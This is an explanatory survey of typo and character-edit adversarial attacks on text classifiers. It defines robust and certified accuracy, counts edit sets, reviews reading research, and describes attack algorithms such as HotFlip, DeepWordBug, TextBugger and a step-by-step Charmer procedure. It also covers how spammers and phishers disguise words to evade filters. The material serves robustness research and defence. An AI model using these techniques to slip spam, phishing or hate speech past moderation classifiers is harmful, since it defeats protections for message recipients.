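# Character-level edits and typos as worst-case perturbations of text classifiers

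## Text classifiers, tokens and worst-case accuracy

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes. A sentiment classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and a topic classifier sorts news stories into subjects such as sport and business. Spam and toxicity filters determine whether a message reaches its readers. Gmail, YouTube and Google Play use text classifiers to catch phishing, scams and inappropriate comments, according to Google (2023). Most modern classifiers are neural networks that compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. A large language model can also classify text if the developer adds an instruction to name the class.

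Changing one or two letters in a text can change a classifier's prediction. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) describe a classifier that correctly labelled the film review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as positive. Swapping two letters to make "beuatiful" changed the label to negative, as did dropping a letter to make "dwnbeat". Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, meaning a text altered to cause an error without changing its correct label. An edit that turns "not" into "now" may reverse a review's meaning, in which case a new prediction is not an error. Pruthi and colleagues therefore asked human readers to check whether the sentiment had changed. Readers found the original sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier, and in 49 of 50 unaltered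 reviews.

### Three ways of reading text

A neural network takes numbers as input, so a program first splits the text into units and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The choice of unit determines how a typo changes these numbers.

The oldest choice of token is the whole word. The developer fixes a vocabulary, such as the ten thousand most frequent words, and the program replaces every other word with a single "unknown" symbol, UNK. "Beuatiful", "beautifull" and "beatiful" all become UNK, so the classifier loses the word but receives the same input in all three cases. At the other extreme, the program feeds in single characters, so no word is unknown, but every misspelling is a different input. Subword tokenizers lie between the two, keeping common words whole and splitting rarer strings into pieces.

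Pruthi and colleagues found that classifiers that read characters or subwords coped worse with typos than classifiers that read whole words, even though a typo leaves most of the word intact. They trained three small recurrent networks, which process a sentence unit by unit, and compared them with BERT, a language model from 2018 that reads subword tokens. The attacker could swap, drop, add or replace letters inside a word, and was limited to one or two edits per review.

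| Input units | Accuracy on unaltered reviews (%) | After one chosen edit (%) | After two chosen edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and characters together | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Subword tokens (BERT) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

A single edit lowered the accuracy of even the best of these models below the 50% or so expected from random guessing between two classes. Pruthi and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of options open to the attacker. Against a whole-word model, the attacker can do little more than blank out a word, whereas against the other models nearly every edit produces a new input and so another chance of an error. BERT differs from the other three models in many ways besides its use of subwords, so its results do not isolate the effect of subwords. The three recurrent networks can be compared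 more fairly, and among them the whole-word model was the most robust. All four models and their accuracies date from 2019.

### Misspelling as a way past filters

Spammers were exploiting this weakness well before neural classifiers became standard. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* recounts that early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and mail programs began discarding it. Filters then began to scan the message body for words like "viagra". Spammers responded by writing "v.ia.g.ra" and by putting HTML comments, which mail programs don't display, in the middle of words. Some filters then stripped out the stray punctuation and counted it as further evidence of spam.

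In 2005 Lee and Ng, in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, listed disguised words from real emails, among them "r.efina.nce" for refinance, "mort gage" for mortgage and "v1@gra" for viagra. People read these without trouble. A filter that learns from examples can learn any one of them. After a few messages containing "mort gage", it will treat "mort" and "gage" as signs of spam. But there are practically unlimited ways to disguise a word, and Lee and Ng thought a filter was unlikely to see them all in any reasonable time. Rules from a tool built to detect disguised words missed 6 of their 12 examples. This is much of the reason to examine how a classifier behaves on every allowed misspelling, not only those that have already appeared.

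The academic study of such attacks also began with spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could make a linear classifier misclassify an email while keeping the email readable. A linear classifier adds up a weight for each feature of the message. The better-known results on images and deep networks came ten years later.

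Spammers are no longer the only people who disguise words to evade classifiers. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) distinguishes accidental misspellings from intentional ones, which include words that users disguise to get hate speech past automatic moderation. Google describes lookalike letters and invisible characters as routine tricks against its own classifiers. In Gmail's spam filter, it replaced the component that turns text into numbers with one designed to resist such tricks, and the spam detection rate rose by 38% while false alarms fell by 19.4%. The new component also changed the model's size and design, so typo resistance may account for only some of that gain.

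Attackers were still using such edits in 2026. Microsoft (2026) found phishing emails about business loans in which the sender had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding". The recipient sees an ordinary word, but a classifier may receive "fun", an odd symbol and "ding", without the token it learned to associate with loan scams. Microsoft's detector for these characters flagged roughly 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages in a day and stayed at high volume until mid-May. It is weaker evidence that the edits work, because other layers of Microsoft's protection, such as checks on the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible character. However, that figure describes the whole system, and a text classifier alone can't check the sender's reputation.

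### Measuring the worst case

Four English datasets recur in this research:

- SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, each with a positive or negative label.
- IMDB contains whole film reviews with the same two labels, and so much longer texts.
- AG-News contains short news items under four topics.
- GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. SST-2 is one of them, and another asks whether two sentences mean the same thing.

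The usual score on such a dataset is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered texts that the classifier gets right. To measure the worst case, researchers first fix an uncertainty set $B(x)$ for each text $x$. It contains the altered versions of $x$ on which the classifier must keep the right answer, for instance every string within a budget of $k$ single-character edits, and it contains $x$ itself. Write $f(x)$ for the prediction, $y$ for the right class, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for the indicator, which is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy, in the form that Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, give it, is

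$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]\Big].$$

The minimum of a list of zeros and ones is 1 only if every entry is 1. A text therefore counts as correct only if the classifier is right on all its versions, even when there are thousands. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ then averages this minimum over the dataset.

The set $B(x)$ is usually too large to check in full, so researchers approximate the minimum from above or below. Attack accuracy approximates it from above: a search picks one altered version $a(x)$ from the set, and researchers test the classifier on it. Certified accuracy approximates it from below by counting only the texts for which researchers can prove mathematically that no version in the set makes the classifier err.

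A toy example shows how the three relate. It uses the positive review "a fine film" and allows three edits. The table gives the margin for two imaginary classifiers, which is the score of the right class minus the highest other score. A positive margin means a correct answer.

| Version | Margin, classifier A | Margin, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| a fine film | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| a fne film | 1.4 | 1.4 |
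| a fien film | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a find film | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Classifier A fails on "a find film", so its robust score on this review is 0. An attack that tries only the first two misspellings finds no error and gives a score of 1, which is too high. An attack that also tries the third gives the correct score of 0. There can be no valid proof that A is robust on this review, because it isn't.

Classifier B is right on all four versions, so its robust score is 1, and its score under every attack is also 1. A certification method, however, computes a lower bound on the margin rather than the exact margin. If that bound is −0.5 when the true minimum is 0.2, the proof fails and the certified score is 0.

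In general, an attack picks a member of $B(x)$, and its result there cannot be lower than the minimum over all members. A proof succeeds only where the minimum is 1. The inequalities hold for each text and survive averaging:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{cert}} \;\le\; \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}} \;\le\; \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}.$$

They hold only if all three use the same uncertainty set. For example, a certificate against letter replacements gives no lower bound on accuracy against letter insertions.

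*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports all of these quantities for small character-level convolutional networks. For one network on SST-2 with a budget of one edit, clean accuracy was 69.95% and attack accuracy was 48.81%. Each sentence's perturbation set held at most 33,742 strings, and testing them all gave an exact robust accuracy of 48.78%, only 0.03 points below the attack accuracy. Two certification methods could prove only 16.06% and 14.57%, more than 30 points below the exact value. With two edits, the exhaustive check took too long to run, so the exact value could be anywhere between the certified accuracy of 0.73% and the attack accuracy of 30.70%.

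Many papers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors. In the one-edit case above, the rate is about 30%, since the attack reduced accuracy from 69.95% to 48.81%. The success rate doesn't measure clean accuracy, so attacks on a poor classifier can still have a low success rate.

Fawcett objects to judging a spam filter by accuracy at all, because losing a legitimate message is usually far worse than letting one advertisement through. The same objection applies to robust accuracy, which also counts errors on altered versions of legitimate messages, even though their senders have no reason to disguise anything.

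### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss small. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the scores move away from the right answer, and training uses it because the indicator jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no hint of which way to adjust. Training for the worst case replaces the loss on each text with the highest loss in its uncertainty set:

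$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ stands for the classifier's scores. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines its attack by exactly this inner maximum.

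Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as computing robust accuracy, and approximations can likewise be too low or too high. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst version a search finds, which may understate the true maximum and leave the model vulnerable to a better search. Certifiably robust training uses an upper bound on the loss, which overstates the maximum. Jones and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that these bounds became looser as networks grew and were useless for a model the size of BERT.

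### What the attacker knows

The success of a search depends partly on what the attacker knows about the classifier. In the white-box setting, as Biggio and Roli define it, the attacker knows the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit texts and observe the resulting labels or scores. In the intermediate gray-box setting, the attacker knows roughly what kind of model is in use, trains a substitute on similar data and hopes that errors found on the substitute also occur on the target. Even a black-box attacker knows what the classifier is for, and can guess, for example, which words a spam filter weighs heavily.

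White-box access matters less for typos than for images. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can compute which small numerical change to the input would raise the loss fastest, but letters can't be changed by small amounts, so the computed direction may not correspond to any real edit. Trial and error needs only the model's outputs. Pruthi and colleagues' one-edit attack works this way, trying the allowed edits until the prediction flips.

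Robust accuracy does not depend on an attacker's access to the classifier, because the minimum over $B(x)$ is the same for every attacker. Access affects how close an attack comes to that minimum and how many queries it needs. A spammer who can test only a few messages may do much less damage than a filter's robust accuracy suggests.

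## Which edits the attacker may make

Robust accuracy depends on the uncertainty set $B(x)$, so two papers can report very different figures for the same classifier if they allow different edits. To define the set, researchers have to decide what counts as one edit, how many edits the attacker gets, and which parts of the text the attacker may not change.

### Edit distance

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and at distance 2 from "Haloo". Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the standard recursive definition. Write $|S|$ for the length of a string $S$, $S_1$ for its first character and $S_{2:}$ for everything after the first character. Then

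$$d(S,T)=\begin{cases}|S| & \text{if } |T|=0\\ |T| & \text{if } |S|=0\\ d(S_{2:},T_{2:}) & \text{if } S_1=T_1\\ 1+\min\big\{d(S_{2:},T_{2:}),\; d(S_{2:},T),\; d(S,T_{2:})\big\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The distance between $S$ and $T$ is the smallest number of edits that turns $S$ into $T$. If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If the first characters match, they need no edit, and the distance is that between the rest of the two strings. If they differ, one edit can replace the first character of $S$ with that of $T$, delete it, or insert the first character of $T$ in front of it.

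Take "film" and the typo "flim". The two f's match, which leaves "ilm" and "lim", and these begin with different letters.

- Replacing "i" with "l" leaves "lm" to compare with "im", which takes one more replacement.
- Deleting "i" leaves "lm" to compare with "lim", which takes one insertion.
- Inserting "l" leaves "ilm" to compare with "im", which takes one deletion.

Every route takes two edits, so $d(\text{film},\text{flim})=2$. A typist would regard "flim" as one slip, and the Damerau variant of the distance counts it as one edit. The variant adds an option to the minimum. If the first two characters of $S$ are those of $T$ in reverse order, both pairs can be crossed off together as one edit.

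A Levenshtein budget of one edit excludes every swap of two different letters, so a proof of robustness at Levenshtein distance 1 does not cover typos such as "flim" or "beuatiful". A budget of two covers any single swap but also allows many other strings.

To list every string within one Levenshtein edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues put an empty slot before, between and after the letters. The word "hello" then has 11 positions, made up of five letters and six slots. Filling a slot is an insertion, overwriting a letter is a replacement, and emptying a letter's position is a deletion. Each position can hold any of 26 letters or be empty, which gives $11\times 27=297$ combinations. These produce 281 different strings, because some combinations give the same result (deleting either "l" gives "helo"). For larger edit budgets, they repeat the procedure on every string found so far, so the set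 grows exponentially with the number of edits.

### Keyboard typos

Many researchers let the attacker replace a character only with one from an adjacent key, as in the typo "sern" for "seen". Pruthi and colleagues allow any neighbour on the QWERTY layout. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allows just one neighbour for each letter.

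This restriction keeps their sets small enough to count by hand. The review "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters. With up to three keyboard typos, the attacker can choose one letter in 26 ways, two in 325 ways and three in 2,600 ways, for a total of 2,951 altered reviews. The largest one-edit set Huang and colleagues found in the SST-2 test data has 206 texts, the original plus one variant for each of its 205 letters. That set grows to 21,116 texts with up to two edits and 1,436,026 with up to three.

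In their work on certification, Abad Rocamora and colleagues let the attacker insert, delete or replace any character. Both papers describe their budget as one edit, but the certification paper's largest set for SST-2 has 33,742 strings, more than 160 times the size of the keyboard set. For AG-News, the maximum rises from 722 to 85,686.

### A budget for the text or for each word

Researchers limit the number of edits in two ways. Some let the attacker make at most $k$ edits in the whole text, wherever they do most damage. Jones and colleagues instead let the attacker make one edit in every word, independently of the others. If the text consists of the words $x_1,\dots,x_L$ and $B(x_i)$ is the set of allowed versions of the word $x_i$, the uncertainty set contains every combination:

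$$B(x)=\big\{(\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_L) : \tilde{x}_i\in B(x_i)\text{ for every } i\big\}.$$

Each budget allows some texts that the other forbids. "Thhe mvie ws misrable" has one edit in each word, so the per-word budget allows it, but its four edits exceed a whole-text budget of two. "The movie was mserble" is within that whole-text budget, but both of its edits are in the same word, which the per-word budget forbids.

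To keep the text legible, Pruthi et al. and Jones et al. also forbid the attacker to change the first or last letter of any word. Pruthi et al. further exclude words of fewer than four letters and stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "with". Jones et al. allow edits to these words, so their attacker may turn "the movie was miserable" into "thae mvie wis misreable", but not into "th movie as miserable", where "the" has lost its last letter and "was" its first.

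| Source | Operations | Budget | Off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | Insertion, deletion, swap, keyboard typo | One or two edits per text | First and last letters, stopwords, words under four letters |
| Jones and colleagues | Insertion, deletion, swap, replacement by any letter | One edit in every word | First and last letters |
| Huang and colleagues | Keyboard typo, one neighbour per letter | One to six edits per text | Spaces and punctuation |
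| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Insertion, deletion, replacement by any character | One or two edits per text in the main tests | Nothing |

### Counting the variants of a sentence

Jones and colleagues report that even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants under their rules. The number comes from counting the versions of each word.

For "movie", the "m" and the "e" are fixed, so the attacker can work only on "ovi".

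- There are four gaps between the letters, and each can take any of 26 letters, which makes 104 insertions. Three of these are duplicates, because a second "o" gives "moovie" whether it goes before or after the first, and the same holds for "v" and "i". That leaves 101.
- Deleting one of the three inner letters gives 3 strings: "mvie", "moie" and "move".
- Replacing one of them with any of the 25 other letters gives 75.
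- Swapping neighbours gives 2, "mvoie" and "moive".

With the unedited word, the total is $101+3+75+2+1=182$. The other words work the same way.

| Word | Insertions | Deletions | Replacements | Swaps | Unedited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 51 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| movie | 101 | 3 | 75 | 2 | 1 | 182 |
| was | 51 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| miserable | 201 | 7 | 175 | 6 | 1 | 390 |

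A word of $n\ge 3$ letters with no doubled letters has $52n-78$ versions. The attacker chooses each word's version independently, so the counts multiply: $78\times182\times78\times390=431{,}842{,}320$.

This number is large mainly because the attacker may edit every word at once. If the attacker may make the same edits to only some of the words, the set is far smaller.

| Most words the attacker may edit | Texts in the set |
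|---|---|
| 1 | 725 |
| 2 | 164,843 |
| 3 | 14,387,359 |
| 4 | 431,842,320 |

The gap widens for real reviews, which are longer. Jones and colleagues calculate that an SST-2 review has 5 million variants on average under the rules of Pruthi and colleagues with two edited words, and $10^{97}$ under their own rules. If the second figure is an arithmetic mean, the longest reviews account for most of it, because at 182 versions per word a review needs about 43 words to reach $10^{97}$, and SST-2 sentences average only about 100 characters. A review of 18 five-letter words would have about $5\times10^{40}$ variants, still far too many to test one by one.

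A larger set of allowed edits doesn't always do proportionally more damage. Jones and colleagues tested their protected classifier against attackers who could edit only a few words. On each of six GLUE tasks, an attacker who could edit four words lowered its accuracy as much as one who could edit every word. The result may not carry over to unprotected classifiers, for which they could not compute robust accuracy.

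### What scrambled letters cost readers

Both groups justify fixing the outer letters by citing psychological research on reading. *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition* (Rawlinson, 1976) reports about 16 experiments in which adults and children read distorted words. One condition kept the first two and last two letters of each word in place and randomized the order of the rest, while a comparison condition replaced the rest with x's. Rawlinson concluded that readers identify the middle letters of a word largely independently of their position, and that larger units matter only at the beginning and end of the word.

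A popular version of this idea, which spread online in 2003, held that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in place. Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge replied with sentences that follow the rule but are hard to read, such as "A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet", which begins "A doctor has admitted the manslaughter". Davis suggested several reasons why the original message was so easy to read. Its short words barely changed, and its function words, such as "the" and "be", preserved the grammar. Many of its scrambled words only had neighbouring letters swapped, and none turned into another word.

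These reasons support the rules of Pruthi and colleagues better than those of Jones and colleagues. Pruthi's attacker must leave stopwords and short words alone, which preserves the grammar that helps readers guess the rest, while Jones's per-word attacker can misspell even "the" and "was". But both groups allow only one edit per word, so neither main set of edits contains anything as scrambled as "magltheuansr".

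Jones and colleagues also study a separate set in which the attacker may put the inner letters of a word in any order. For "the movie was miserable", that set is much smaller, with $3!\times7!=30{,}240$ texts. But it includes "mbrlaesie" for "miserable", so the number of variants is a poor guide to how hard they are to read.

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) later measured how much swapped letters slow readers. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, they tracked the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences with swapped letters in about 40% of the words. The students read normal text at 255 words per minute. Swaps inside words slowed them to 227, swaps at the end to 189, and swaps at the beginning to 163. They answered comprehension questions accurately, but half said they had not understood a few words.

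Replacing letters slows reading considerably more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues compare their results with a 1975 experiment in which Rayner and Kaiser replaced letters with others that looked similar or different. The table gives reading time as a multiple of the time for normal text, with the swap results converted from words per minute.

| Position in the word | Swapped neighbours | Similar-looking replacements | Dissimilar replacements |
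|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 1.12 | 2 | 3 |
| End | 1.35 | 2 | 3 |
| Beginning | 1.56 | 2.5 | 4 |

Comprehension also suffered with every type of replacement except swapping in similar-looking letters inside the word. The effect of a single-edit typo is probably smaller than these numbers, since most of the examples replace two letters ("prkylem" for "problem").

More recent studies found the same ordering. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 young adults and 20 people aged 65 or over. Swapped letters slowed both groups' reading without impairing their comprehension, and swaps of outer letters slowed them most. In *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024) showed 100 skilled readers a distorted word just before their eyes reached it, then switched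 to the correct word. Replaced letters disrupted recognition more than swapped ones, and the readers' other cognitive skills made little difference.

This evidence is good support for fixing the outer letters, but it covers only a small part of the sets of edits that researchers use. Of the 181 edited versions of "movie", 2 are swaps and 75 are replacements. More than half are insertions, which none of these three eye-movement studies tested. Rayner and colleagues also swapped letters in fewer than half the words in each sentence, and they expected reading to become harder if every word had a swap.

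Restricting replacements to adjacent keys doesn't necessarily make the edited text easier to read. According to *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, which models how the brain represents strings of letters, "FORCET" is closer to "FORGET" than "FORXET" is, because C looks more like G than X does. But adjacency depends on where the keys are, so the restriction would allow G to be replaced with H or F but not with C.

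### Does the right answer stay the same?

Robust accuracy treats the original label as correct for every text in the set. An edit can break this assumption by producing another real word. Deleting one letter turns "movie" into "move", and swapping two turns "calm" into "clam" and "salt" into "slat". Davis points out that such words are also harder for people to recognize as typos, because they are spelled correctly.

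The risk of changing a text's meaning is greatest when the set of allowed edits has no legibility rules. Two deletions turn "unfunny" into "funny", so a plain Levenshtein budget of two can reverse a review's sentiment. Fixing each word's first and last letters prevents this and also stops "not" from becoming "now", but it still allows "best" to become "bust". Excluding stopwords and short words from editing gives extra protection to words like "not", which often determine a sentence's meaning.

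An edit can turn one real word into another without changing the text's correct label. Huang and colleagues tested every allowed keyboard typo and found that changing "choose your reaction" to "choose tour reaction" flipped a classifier's prediction for a review from positive to negative. The rest of the review still includes "that sure is funny", so a reader would hardly change their verdict, and the flip is the classifier's error.

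Typos that are not words can also be ambiguous. Jones and colleagues give the example of "aut", which is one edit from both "at" and "aunt". Context usually shows which word was meant, but there is less context if every other word also has a typo. The website where Davis discussed scrambled text includes an extreme case, "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could mean "The sherpas had pitons and plates" or "The shapers had points and pleats".

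The most direct evidence that labels survive is the human check by Pruthi and colleagues, described earlier, in which all but two of the 50 altered reviews kept their sentiment. All 50 had fooled the classifier, which makes the check more demanding than one on random typos, because edits that change the meaning are likely to change the prediction too. But the sample is small. If one in ten such edits changed the sentiment, a sample of 50 would still contain two or fewer reviews with changed sentiment about 11% of the time.

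The check also covers only sentiment, and only attacks limited to one or two edits under strict legibility rules. It provides little evidence about texts with a typo in every word, and it doesn't resolve the question for tasks that depend on exact names. If the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question about Mary, changing "Mary" to "Macy" may change the right answer. When a set contains texts like this, even a perfect reader would have a robust accuracy below 100%.

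### Typos that people really make

Researchers generally take the four operations from studies of typing. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) summarises the usual causes of each. Typists replace a letter by hitting the key next to it, insert one by catching an adjacent key along with the right one, and delete one by missing a keystroke. Swaps often happen when the two hands are out of sync.

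Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021), in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, measured how common each kind of error is in searches on the business software HubSpot. They looked for pairs of similar queries that the same user had entered close together. If one query was at least 15 times as popular as the other, they took the rarer one to be a typo. They found 195,665 such pairs at a Damerau distance of 1. The table compares these typos with the 181 edited versions of "movie" that the rules of Jones and colleagues allow.

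| Edit | Share of HubSpot typos (%) | Share of edited versions of "movie" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 32.7 | 55.8 |
| Replacement | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| Deletion | 17.7 | 1.7 |
| Swap | 10.8 | 1.1 |

Deletions and swaps make up 28% of the real typos but less than 3% of the set, because there are far fewer ways to drop or swap letters than to add one. Other collections of typos are broadly similar. Replacements account for 38.3% of the typos from the programming site GitHub in *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023). Most of the 39,171 Twitter typos that *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020) analyses are replacements, insertions and deletions, while swaps are relatively rare.

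Typing errors don't involve random letters either. Kuznetsov and Urdiales found that people tend to confuse letters that are close on the keyboard or sound alike, and that typos are more common towards the end of a query. This makes protecting last letters a poor simplification if the aim is to cover real typing errors. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) lists "shoudl" for "should" as a typical swap, which changes the last letter. It also describes alternation errors, such as "thses" for "these", which take two edits even under the Damerau variant.

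Kuznetsov and Urdiales discarded typos made up entirely of known words, so the HubSpot figures cannot be used to estimate how often a typo produces another real word. They also kept only pairs one edit apart. They cite an earlier estimate that 80–95% of all typos fall into the four categories.

Some deliberate misspellings are not attacks. Sperduti and Moreo mention people who add many o's to "wow" for emphasis. So many insertions in one word fall outside both the per-word set and a small budget for the whole text. The extra letters also strengthen the opinion in the text, so a sentiment classifier that ignored them would lose some information.

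Typo frequencies matter a good deal if the aim is to handle accidents. Kuznetsov and Urdiales trained two identical spelling correctors, one on artificial typos with realistic frequencies and the other on typos chosen uniformly at random. The first corrected 56.8% of the real HubSpot typos and the second 43.7%. On a list of common misspellings from Wikipedia, the scores were much closer, at 65.9% and 63.6%, so part of the advantage came from matching HubSpot's own users. Robust accuracy ignores frequency, so a text counts as an error if a single misspelling fools the classifier, even one that no typist would make. That is appropriate for a spammer who can search for that misspelling, but it can greatly understate how well a classifier copes with careless typing.

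## Searching for harmful edits and training on them

Testing every text in the uncertainty set is rarely practical beyond one edit. A sentence of 100 lower-case letters and spaces has about 5,300 versions within one Levenshtein edit, 14 million within two and over 20 billion within three. If the classifier takes a millisecond per text, testing them all takes about five seconds for one edit, four hours for two and most of a year for three. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that finding the worst version is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks, so there is probably no fast method that always succeeds.

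Attackers therefore search only part of the set. Most make one edit at a time instead of testing combinations, and many test only the edits that look most promising.

### Estimating an edit's effect from gradients

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, attack classifiers that read single characters, and they assume the attacker knows the model's parameters. Such a classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector. This is a list with one entry per symbol of the alphabet, where the entry for the actual character is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1. If $J$ is the loss and $x_{ij}$ is the vector for the $j$-th character of the $i$-th word, the replacement changes the loss by approximately

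$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}.$$

Suppose the derivatives at the last letter of "mood" are 0.1 for "d", 0.3 for "n" and 0.8 for "p". Replacing "d" with "n" should then raise the loss by 0.2, and replacing it with "p" by 0.7. The attacker can estimate the effect of every possible replacement in the text with one forward pass, which computes the prediction, and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives. Testing the replacements directly would take a forward pass for each.

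HotFlip treats an insertion as several replacements, because the rest of the word shifts to the right. Turning "you" into "yoTu" replaces "u" with "T" and the empty place after it with "u". HotFlip treats deletions the same way, except that the letters shift to the left. The attack adds up the estimated effects of the replacements and divides by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of replacements, so that edits near the start of a long word don't score higher merely because they move more letters.

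An attacker can choose several edits greedily by making the best single edit, recomputing the derivatives and repeating. A greedy search can miss edits that only work together. Suppose a text has a margin of 2.0 and three possible edits. Edit A alone lowers the margin to 1.2, B to 1.5 and C to 1.6. A and B together lower it to 0.4, and A and C to 0.5, but B and C lower it to −0.1, so the classifier mislabels the text. A greedy search starts with A, so it misses this pair. Beam search keeps the best few partial results instead of just one. With a beam width of two, it keeps both A and B after the first step, then finds B and C together.

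HotFlip needs about 100 forward and 100 backward passes to make ten edits with a beam width of ten. Testing every replacement at each step would take about 1.4 million forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG-News, allowing it to change up to 10% of the characters as long as no edit produced another known word. In one story about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when only errors made with at least 90% confidence counted. Greedy search did worse, particularly at high confidence. The edits had little effect on crowd workers, whose median accuracy at sorting the stories by topic was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered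 versions.

The estimate is a straight-line approximation, which is accurate for small changes, but replacing a character switches one input entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. HotFlip also needs a model that takes characters as input. BERT's input is subword tokens, so it has no separate entry for each letter in a word.

### Ranking words by importance

An attacker who can't see the parameters can still find out which words matter. DeepWordBug, the attack that Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced, uses only the classifier's output scores. It gives each word an importance score and then misspells the highest-ranked words. In the sentence "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", there are several ways to score "favorite":

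- The replace-1 score is the drop in the predicted class's score when the "unknown" symbol replaces the word.
- The temporal head score is the score of "This is definitely my favorite" minus the score of "This is definitely my".
- The temporal tail score is the score of "favorite restaurant" minus the score of "restaurant".
- The combined score is the head score plus a weighted tail score.

DeepWordBug then makes a simple random edit to each chosen word, so "Artist" can become "Artsit", "Arxist", "Artst" or "Articst". Gao and colleagues reasoned that nearly any misspelling would work, because a word-level classifier replaces them all with the same unknown symbol. Across eight datasets, the attack reduced accuracy by an average of 68% for a word-level recurrent network and 48% for a character-level convolutional one.

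For classifiers that read characters or subwords, the choice of misspelling matters. *TextBugger* (2018) describes an attack that tries a sample of misspellings for each important word and keeps the most harmful. It deceived commercial text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Some of the successful texts had been written to fool a different model on the attacker's own computer. Both DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words only once, so they don't account for how one edit can change the importance of the other words.

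### Testing every edit at each step

Pruthi and colleagues skip the ranking and try every allowed edit in their one-edit attack, which gives the exact robust accuracy for that set of edits. Their two-edit attack keeps the single edit that most reduced the classifier's confidence, then tries every allowed edit to the remaining words. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, but the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

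Jones and colleagues let the attacker misspell every word, so they need a search that takes less computation. They use a beam search of width five that goes through the text word by word, and for each word they sample no more misspellings than it has letters. For "movie", that is at most 5 of the 181 allowed. Even this limited search reduced BERT's average accuracy on six GLUE tasks from 86.2% to 6.6%.

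### Charmer

Testing every edit is slow on long texts. Charmer, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, also adds one edit at a time, but it first narrows down where to make it. Its loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so the attack succeeds once the loss reaches zero. Charmer works as follows:

1. Put a placeholder in every gap, as when listing all one-edit strings, so that each gap and each character is a position.
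2. At each position in turn, put in a test character (a space), remove the remaining placeholders and measure the loss. If the position already holds a space, delete it instead.
3. Keep the 20 positions with the highest loss.
4. At each of these positions, try every character that occurs in the dataset, and also try leaving the position empty.
5. Keep the edit with the highest loss. If the classifier is now wrong, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the altered text, until the budget runs out.

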